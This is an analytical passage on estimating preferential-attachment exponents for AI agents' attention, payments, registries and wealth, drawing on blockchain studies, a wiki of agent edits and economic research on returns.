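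*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used these logs to study how 1,201 accounts chose pages. The only overview of the site was a list of recent edits. Each time an account edited a page that was new to it, the researchers treated all pages in the last 100 lines of that list as pages it could have chosen.

Accounts chose each page roughly in proportion to its share of those lines, so a page with a fifth of the lines received about a fifth of the choices. The fitted value of 0.87 is the slope of a straight line through the probabilities, not an exponent on degree.

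Pages with many recent edits usually had many earlier editors too, so De Marzo and colleagues separated the two effects. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier editors, a page with ten recent lines was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one, which gives an exponent of about 0.9 for recent visibility. Among pages with similar visibility, the chance of being chosen rose about 2.3-fold once a page had a few editors, then stayed flat up to fifty. Beyond the first few editors, the exponent for accumulated popularity was close to zero.

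Recency alone was enough to make attention very unequal. In a simple simulation, accounts created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the most recent 100. About 2.8% of the simulated pages attracted at least 20 accounts, compared with 3.1% of the real ones. Every edit puts a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent is likely to see it. Once a page drops off the list, it loses this advantage, however popular it was.

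A researcher who had only each page's total edits would probably mistake this for preferential attachment, because pages with many edits are also more likely to be on the list. The wiki study attributes the pattern to recency and rejects accumulated popularity as the cause, but the Moltbook study by De Marzo and colleagues cites it to support the idea that agents connect preferentially to popular content.

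### Payments that operators make to themselves

x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for data or computing at the moment it requests them, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The payments go through public blockchains, so anyone can count them. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 136.7 million payments on a blockchain called Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The Gini coefficient was above 0.98 for both payers and recipients. Solana, a second blockchain, had another 49.5 million payments by a looser count and was similarly concentrated.

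Most of the payments on Base say little about how sellers attract customers. Ling and colleagues traced where the wallets got their money and where it went next:

| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money circulates within a closed group | 21.2% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same group of linked wallets | 63.8% |
| Unattributed: no link found | 15.0% |

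Some of the last group may be fictitious too, since some links may have gone undetected. By value, 54% of the total was fictitious, which leaves at most $20.3 million of independent trade. Only $187,861, or 0.4% of the total, could be traced to a service in the protocol's main catalogue. The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base led to just 811 recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10.

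Faking payments is cheap because the intermediary that submits a payment also covers the transaction fee. Fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Ling and colleagues argue that the number of payments therefore measures the incentive to generate them, not how widely agents use the protocol.

The very high Gini coefficients largely reflect how operators arranged their own wallets. This would also affect an estimate of γ, even though the blockchain records the date, payer and recipient of every payment. If operators' scripts pay their own wallets at different fixed rates, the measured kernel can look linear even though no buyer has chosen a seller, as in de Blasio and Aalen's network without feedback.

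A better estimate would start from the 20.5 million unattributed payments and count only the first payment between each payer and recipient, because a program that buys the same data every minute is not making a new choice each time. Even then, the blockchain does not record which other sellers the agent considered.

### Registries where one owner can create many agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents and of feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains from their launch until 13 May 2026.

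| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Registered in batches | 48.3% | 0.02% | 7.8% |
| Gini coefficient of ownership | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of the total. Batches cannot be the only cause of concentrated ownership, because Base has nearly the same Gini coefficient with far fewer batches. Xiong and colleagues suggest that platforms that register agents for their users explain part of the concentration.

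The owner of a wallet with a thousand agents created them or received them from a platform, so the wallet did not attract them as a paper attracts citations. Most of the agents are placeholders that offer no service. Counting each agent as a separate draw would also exaggerate the evidence, since a single decision produced the largest batch, of 182 agents. Kondor and colleagues faced a similar problem with Bitcoin balances.

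Feedback is closer to attachment, because it has to come from an account other than the agent's owner or operator. But Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake accounts among 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the suspicious feedback left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum with no feedback, compared with 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base. An estimate from the raw records would therefore mostly reflect manufactured reputations.

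### A credit economy with 22 agents

AITRAP, which is much smaller, opened in October 2026 with 22 agents. They add steps of reasoning to shared problems and earn credits when others build on their work. In nine days they produced about 96,000 steps. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports that the top four agents had 97.2% of the activity scores on 19 October and 49.4% on 25 October. If some of the 22 agents are counted as one participant, the later figure is 56.7%.

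The platform changed its rules twice in between. On 19 October it introduced a milder progressive tax on earnings. Two days later it changed both the rewards for different kinds of step and the program that decides which kind an agent attempts. Lei and Lei do not attribute the fall to any one of these changes.

After the second change, the top ten agents held a steady 92–93%. Lei and Lei did not keep the top-ten share for 19 October, but it must have been at least 97.2%, because the top four alone held that much. The top-ten share therefore fell by at least four percentage points before it levelled off.

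The 22 agents were present throughout, so the natural comparison is an urn with a fixed set of holders. Under the linear rule, the four leaders would have kept about 97% of the total. If all 22 agents had shared the new activity equally, the total would have had to grow at least 2.5-fold in six days to bring the leaders' share down to 49.4%. Such growth is possible on such a new platform, but it means that past success gave the leaders little or no advantage during those days. The calculation assumes that scores only accumulate and that the scoring method did not change.

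The evidence also needs independent confirmation. One of the two researchers, Lei Zhenbing, created and operates AITRAP, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The archived snapshots cover only 22 to 24 October, so nobody can check either top-four figure against stored data.

A researcher would have to estimate AITRAP's kernel from what the platform actually paid, because its published rules would be an unreliable guide. The platform announced a tenfold bonus for continuing long chains of reasoning. Lei and Lei reconstructed four conditions for the bonus and found 354 cases that met them, but only 36 received it. Payment also required another agent to build on the new step, and 17 cases that met this condition too still received nothing.

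### The records needed to estimate γ

The wiki study comes closest to identifying the kernel because it relates each choice to the alternatives visible at the time. The figures for Moltbook, x402, the registries and AITRAP are mostly Gini coefficients, top shares and tail exponents, which cannot identify the kernel. In several cases, though, much of the necessary data already exists.

| System | Existing records | What an estimate of γ still needs |
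|---|---|---|
| Moltbook comments | The time and author of each comment | Complete records for posts with 100 or more comments |
| Moltbook upvotes | Total votes per post | Totals for the same posts at two or more dates |
| x402 payments | The date, payer and recipient of each payment | Removal of linked wallets and repeat purchases |
| ERC-8004 feedback | The date, reviewer and agent | Removal of fake reviewers |
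| AITRAP | The time, author and predecessor of each step | Archived data from a period with unchanged rules |

For AITRAP, it would be better to estimate the kernel for reasoning steps than for agents. With only 22 agents, one agent's habits could determine the result. The 96,000 steps would make it possible to compare steps that others have already continued once, twice or ten times.

Researchers could estimate preferential attachment in Moltbook's upvotes without knowing who cast each vote, because totals at two dates are enough to compare the gains of posts of the same age. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by score, so the estimate would include the feed's effect. To separate that effect, researchers would need a log of what each agent saw, or the platform would have to show some agents the same posts in random order.

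## Which exponent fits AI agents that acquire resources

The platform data do not yield an exponent for agents' money or compute, so the best available guide is how the same resources accumulate for people and companies. If a holding of size $x$ grows at a rate of $c\,x^{\gamma}$ a year, its percentage return is

$$r(x)=c\,x^{\gamma-1}.$$

At γ = 1, every holder earns the same percentage. Below 1 the return falls with size, and above 1 it rises. Suppose that a holder with 100 units earns 5% a year:

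| γ | Return on 100 units | Return on 1,000 units | Return on 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 500% |

The same formula gives the exponent from two measured returns. If one holder has ten times as much money as another and earns 6% instead of 5%, γ is 1.08. Most plausible differences in return therefore put γ close to 1, the value at which the long-run outcome changes.

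When all holders grow this way, each one's share of new growth is its $x^\gamma$ divided by the sum of $x^\gamma$ over all holders. An urn with feedback has the same expected split, so the urn thresholds apply to holders' shares as long as chance plays only a small part.

An agent can gain resources because others choose it, because its existing resources earn more, or because a fixed rule allocates them. These routes can have different exponents, even for a single agent.

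### Customers, tasks and reputation

For AI agents that acquire resources, γ could plausibly be below, equal to or above 1. Buyers with different needs, or buyers who want a second supplier, push γ below 1. Buyers who copy one another's choices at random produce γ = 1. Network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people use it, can push γ above 1, as can comparing several popular candidates. In the experiments with language models, γ ranged from about 0.2 for friends to 1.4 for work contacts, so it probably depends heavily on the kind of choice and what the agent can see.

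In *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, Catovic (2026) modelled competition among software builders, whose numbers are growing as AI makes programming cheaper. In each period a tenth of all attention moves, and each product attracts a share of it proportional to $x^{\gamma}e^{q}$, where $x$ is the attention the product already has and $q$ is its quality. Catovic compared simulations with the US App Store in 2025, which had about 800,000 publishers and 38 billion downloads. The top 1% of publishers received about 70% of downloads, and about a quarter of apps had fewer than 100 downloads. The simulations matched the App Store most closely at γ ≈ 0.6.

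That value does not agree with the paper's own formula. For γ below 1, attention settles in proportion to $e^{q/(1-\gamma)}$, where $q$ is quality. If quality has a standard deviation of $s$, the logarithm of attention has a standard deviation of $s/(1-\gamma)$. Catovic assumed $s = 1.5$, so γ = 0.6 gives 3.75, and the top 1% should then have about 92% of downloads, not the 69% reported for the simulation. A standard deviation of about 2.85 fits both App Store figures, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.47.

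Even this estimate depends on the assumed spread of quality, $s$. If $s$ is 1, the same data give γ ≈ 0.65, and if $s$ is 2.85, they give γ = 0, which means no feedback. The App Store figures are therefore compatible with any exponent from 0 to just below 1.

Catovic's result on entry is more robust because it doesn't require a value for γ. If builders keep entering until the average one breaks even, average attention per builder equals the cost of entry divided by the income from a unit of attention, so it doesn't depend on total attention. If AI agents began to choose software themselves and doubled total attention, the number of builders would roughly double and the average would stay the same. If AI tools halved the cost of entry, the average would halve. Catovic leaves open what happens if many buying agents share the same tastes, which could concentrate their purchases on a few suppliers.

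### Returns on money

A bank that pays the same interest rate on every balance produces γ = 1. A trading strategy can have a lower exponent, because large orders move prices against the trader. Wealthy investors can earn a higher rate of return by spreading the cost of research over a larger sum, taking more risk or buying assets that small investors cannot.

Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used tax records for the whole population of Norway from 2004 to 2015. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. This gap can't be converted directly into an exponent, because people with more debts than assets earned negative returns on average, and $c\,x^{\gamma-1}$ cannot be negative. But returns also rose with wealth among people with positive net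 worth, and fastest at the very top.

*A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (Forbes and Grosskinsky, 2021) is one of two studies that fitted an exponent. It combines household surveys with lists of billionaires and uses γ = 1.075, because that value makes the two sources agree. The surveys alone gave 1.19. With the study's fitted constant, an exponent of 1.075 means an average return of about 3.1% on £100,000 and 6.2% on £1 billion, so the return doubles only when wealth grows about ten-thousandfold.

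Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn*, instead looked for the exponent that would keep Germany's 2021 wealth distribution nearly stable. They found 1.068, assuming that 30% of new wealth comes from wages. This evidence is less direct because they inferred returns from the distribution. They rounded the exponent to 1.1 for their simulations, which increases its distance from the linear value of 1 by about half.

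The departure from linear growth can also change direction over time. Hayati (2025), in *Scale-Dependent Returns and the Interest Rate*, found from US surveys covering 1949 to 2022 that the richest 10% of households earned returns 1.4 percentage points lower than the other 90% before 1980, and 1.7 points higher afterwards. Hayati attributes the reversal to interest rates. Rich households hold more shares and private businesses, which lost value as real rates rose before 1980 and gained value as rates fell. Over the whole period, returns varied little with wealth within the richest 10%.

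The top tenth of US households owns around 70% of household wealth, so its average household is about 21 times as rich as the average household in the rest. If the bottom 90% had earned 4% in both periods, Hayati's gaps would correspond to γ ≈ 0.86 before 1980 and γ ≈ 1.12 afterwards. An exponent fitted to a few decades when shares did well may therefore be a poor guide to the next few decades.

### Skill or size

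Rich people may earn more because they are rich, or they may have become rich because they invest well. Gaillard and Wangner (2021), in *Wealth, Returns, and Taxation*, call the first scale dependence and the second type dependence. Only scale dependence raises γ, but type dependence can look the same in the data.

Suppose two people start with equal wealth, and one always earns 8% a year and the other 3%. Each person's rate of return doesn't depend on their wealth, so γ is 1. After 50 years the first is about 11 times as rich, and a researcher who compared their wealth and returns would calculate γ ≈ 1.4. Fixed differences in quality between papers can similarly make citations look like preferential attachment.

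Type dependence appears to be substantial. Fagereng and colleagues found that observable characteristics, including wealth and risk, explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a fixed effect for each person raised the share to half, and those effects had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality* (2026) interprets the Norwegian evidence as showing that lasting differences in returns come mainly from private businesses. In US data, *Returns Heterogeneity and Consumption Inequality Over the Life Cycle* found that a personal component, interpreted as skill, influenced both earnings and returns.

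The source of an agent's advantage matters more for software than for people, because software can be copied. A poor agent can match one that earns more from a better model by running the same model, but copying the software doesn't help if the richer agent earns more from data or access that poor agents can't afford.

### When a steady income prevents a monopoly

Income that does not depend on wealth can prevent a single winner even if γ is above 1. In Gottfried and Großkinsky's model, a share $r$ of all new wealth is paid as fixed wages, and the rest goes to one holder at a time under the kernel $x^\gamma$. With two identical holders, wages have the same effect as random exposure. They make an equal split stable if $r$ is at least $(\gamma-1)/\gamma$, which is 6% at γ = 1.068.

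Gottfried and Großkinsky suggest that the threshold stays the same for any number of holders with equal wages, but in a large population it applies only to small leads. With 10,000 holders and γ = 1.1, an equal split is stable in their equations once wages supply 9% of new wealth. But a holder who already has a large lead can keep it until wages supply about 45% of new wealth.

Their simulations with unequal German wages are consistent with this. At $r = 0.3$, a person on the lowest wage who started with everything would keep 45% of all wealth in the long run. At $r = 0.5$, the outcome no longer depended on who started rich. They estimated $r$ at between 0.20 and 0.27 in Germany from 2013 to 2019. In the model, though, wealth takes hundreds of years to reach its final distribution, so the long-run result is not a forecast.

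For an AI agent, the equivalent of a wage is a regular budget from its operator that does not depend on the agent's balance. Such budgets could keep agents' holdings roughly equal if γ is only slightly above 1 and no agent starts far ahead.

### Compute

The exponent for compute depends on how the holder uses it. A company that rents out identical machines at a fixed price doubles its income when it doubles its machines, so γ is 1. Fixed costs raise the exponent for small holders, but this economy of scale can almost vanish as they grow. Suppose each unit earns 10% a year and running the business costs 5 units a year. A holder of 100 units then earns 5%, a holder of 1,000 earns 9.5% and a holder of 10,000 earns 9.95%. The exponent is 1.28 between the first two sizes but only 1.02 between the last two.

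Training better models has strongly diminishing technical returns. Halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). If a developer spends its income on more compute at a constant price, the exponent γ depends on how much more customers pay for fewer errors. If halving the errors doubles income, γ is only about 0.15. For γ to reach 1, halving the errors would have to multiply income by 90. That is hard to imagine for most tasks, but it could happen over a limited range if nearly all customers switch to the most reliable model.

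In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will make the capabilities of rich and poor developers converge, even if the rich ones scale up exponentially faster. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three, later showed that this depends on how one measures capability. Developers' scores eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit that grows regularly, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

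Suppose two developers both start with a 10% error rate, and one's effective compute grows tenfold every year while the other's doubles. By the same scaling rule, their error rates would be 0.3% and 3.4% after ten years, and 0.008% and 1.2% after twenty. Over that second decade, the gap in accuracy shrinks from about 3 percentage points to 1, but the slower developer goes from making 12 times as many errors as the faster one to about 140 times as many. The gap in percentage points may matter more for a chatbot that answers casual questions, but the ratio of errors matters more for an agent that must complete thousands of steps without a mistake.

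Neither paper gives an exponent for the accumulation of compute. Both assume that the leader's spending grows faster, then examine what the leader gains from the extra compute. A lead in compute could keep growing while its practical value shrinks, or a fixed lead could bring in enough customers to finance a larger lead.

### Rewards that follow a fixed rule

Some systems have an explicit kernel. In a proof-of-work blockchain such as Bitcoin, participants use computing power to compete to add the next block of transactions, and each participant's expected reward is proportional to the power it contributes. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants lock up coins, and their chances of adding the next block are usually proportional to the number of coins they lock up. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) describes rewards proportional to the blocks a participant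 contributes as arguably the most common kind.

If participants restake all their rewards, proof of stake is a linear urn. Each participant's expected share stays constant, and chance matters only while rewards are large compared with the total stake. If the total stake initially equals 100 rewards, a participant who starts with 1% of it ends up with 1% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If it initially equals a million rewards, the standard deviation is only 0.01 points. An agent that spends its rewards or leaves them unstaked falls behind, although the rule favours nobody.

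A designer could choose another exponent, but participants could then gain by changing the number of accounts they use. The table shows the total weight of 100 units held in one account or in a hundred:

| γ | One holder with 100 units | A hundred holders with 1 unit each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

Splitting a holding into $n$ equal parts multiplies its total weight by $n^{1-\gamma}$. An agent therefore gains weight by copying itself and dividing its holdings among the copies when $\gamma$ is below 1, and by merging with other holders when $\gamma$ is above 1.

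Suppose two owners have 100 units each and γ is 1/2. Each has a 50% chance of getting the next unit. If one owner splits its holding into 100 one-unit accounts, its chance rises to 91%. If the other does the same, both are back at 50%. Once every owner has split down to single units, an owner's weight equals the number of units it holds, so the rule is linear for owners even though it is still sublinear for accounts.

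At γ = 2 the incentive reverses. Two owners with 100 units each, facing a third with 200, have a combined one in three chance of getting the next unit. If they merge, their chance rises to one in two.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved that among rules that treat all participants alike, pay out the whole reward and never charge anyone, only the proportional rule prevents both gains from splitting and gains from merging. The proof assumes that participants care only about their average reward. When each reward goes to a single random winner, participants who dislike risk have a reason to merge even under the proportional rule, which helps explain why Bitcoin miners form pools. Dividing every reward among all participants removes this reason.

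These incentives are especially strong for AI agents, because creating another copy or account can cost almost nothing. A platform that gives every account the same free allowance has γ = 0, so an operator with a hundred accounts gets a hundred allowances. Estimates of γ should therefore group accounts by owner wherever possible. Splitting alone doesn't create resources, though. A hundred copies with one unit of compute each have the same total as one agent with a hundred units.

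### Individual shares and the joint share

The kernel governs how resources divide among holders. How much AI agents hold in total relative to people also depends on how many agents there are, what they start with and whether their returns differ from people's.

Suppose ten people have 90 units each and a hundred agents have one unit each, so the agents jointly hold 10%. All of them compete under the same kernel:

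| γ | Agents' joint chance of getting the next unit | Agents' joint share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 51% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | about 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | almost certainly close to zero |

The sublinear rule produces the most equal individual holdings and the largest joint share for agents, because agents are the larger group and equal holdings give the larger group more in total. If operators keep adding agents, the joint share rises further while each agent's share falls. The superlinear rule favours whoever is already largest, which is a person in this example but could equally be an agent.

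A difference in returns has a similar effect. If agents together start with 1% of all wealth and earn 10% a year while people earn 5%, agents will hold half after about 99 years. With γ = 1 within each group, all agents can remain equally rich throughout, so the Gini coefficient among agents can stay at zero while their share of all wealth grows.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile AI. The argument concerns the joint position of AI agents and does not require one dominant agent, so evidence for a sublinear kernel would not refute it. Evidence for a superlinear kernel would not confirm it either, because the winner could be a person or a company.

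*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a case with human owners. A country pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI, who use part of the money to buy the country's capital. The foreign owners end up with about 70% of the capital stock if the fees stay at about an eighth of output, and almost all of it if the fees grow as automation spreads. A tax on residents' wealth can make residents more equal, but it does not reach the foreign owners, so it cannot stop the country's capital from passing to them.

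Recorded payments between agents are still tiny. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about $38 per buyer and $8 per seller. These figures don't measure holdings, and earlier tracing showed that many x402 payments moved between linked wallets. The wallets generally belong to operators, so an agent's balance is usually part of a person's or company's wealth. Anyone estimating the joint share has to decide whether to count money that agents own, money they control or money they earn for someone else.

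### Spending, taxes, luck and shutdown

In the basic network models, nodes never lose links, but agents use up money and compute. This loss can change the outcome even if the kernel stays the same.

Suppose again that a holder with 100 units earns 5%, and that every holder spends 4% of its wealth a year. At γ = 1, all holders grow by 1%. At γ = 1/2, the return falls to 4% at about 156 units, so every holding moves toward that size. At γ = 1.2, the return is below 4% for holdings under about 33 units, so small holders shrink while larger ones grow. Such a threshold is plausible for agents because they have to pay for the compute they run on. Theft can work against large holders instead, if fuller wallets attract more attackers.

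Taxes can also change the effective exponent by narrowing the gap in returns between rich and poor, as in Norway. Van Langenhove, Lorenz and Schulz-Gebhard (2026) found in *Wealth taxation, capital gains taxation and the inequality-mobility trade-off* that capital gains taxes also make growth rates less variable. This reduces inequality, but the rich and poor change places less often. The result holds whether or not returns rise with wealth.

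Luck also works differently for investments, because a bad year on the stock market can affect a whole fortune at once. In an urn, each new unit is a separate draw, so good and bad luck largely cancel out for large holders. Suppose many holders start with equal wealth and have the same average return, but each one's annual growth varies independently with a standard deviation of 20%. The top 1% would hold about 37% of the total after 100 years and 95% after 400. Forbes and Grosskinsky note that in a fixed group of this kind, the richest holder's share tends to 1 even at γ = 1. So the rule that a linear kernel preserves shares doesn't carry over to risky investments.

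Death limits this process for people. In Wossnig's model, some households persistently earn higher returns than others, but returns do not depend on wealth. A small fraction of households die each period, and poorer newcomers replace them. This turnover and the savings of wage earners keep wealth from condensing, and the top 1% hold about 24% of it.

Yule's formula shows how much turnover matters. If holders die at rate $d$ and surviving fortunes grow at rate $g$ relative to the average, the tail exponent is

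$$\nu = 1+\frac{d}{g}.$$

With $d$ = 2% and $g$ = 1% a year, ν is 3. If $d$ falls to 1.2%, ν is 2.2 and the largest fortunes have a much bigger share of the total.

AI agents do not age, but operators shut them down and replace their models, often within a year or two. Whether this limits concentration depends on what the operator does with the agent's balance. If the operator transfers it to the next agent, the holding survives and $d$ is close to zero. If each new agent starts with a small fixed budget, turnover could be much faster among agents than among people.
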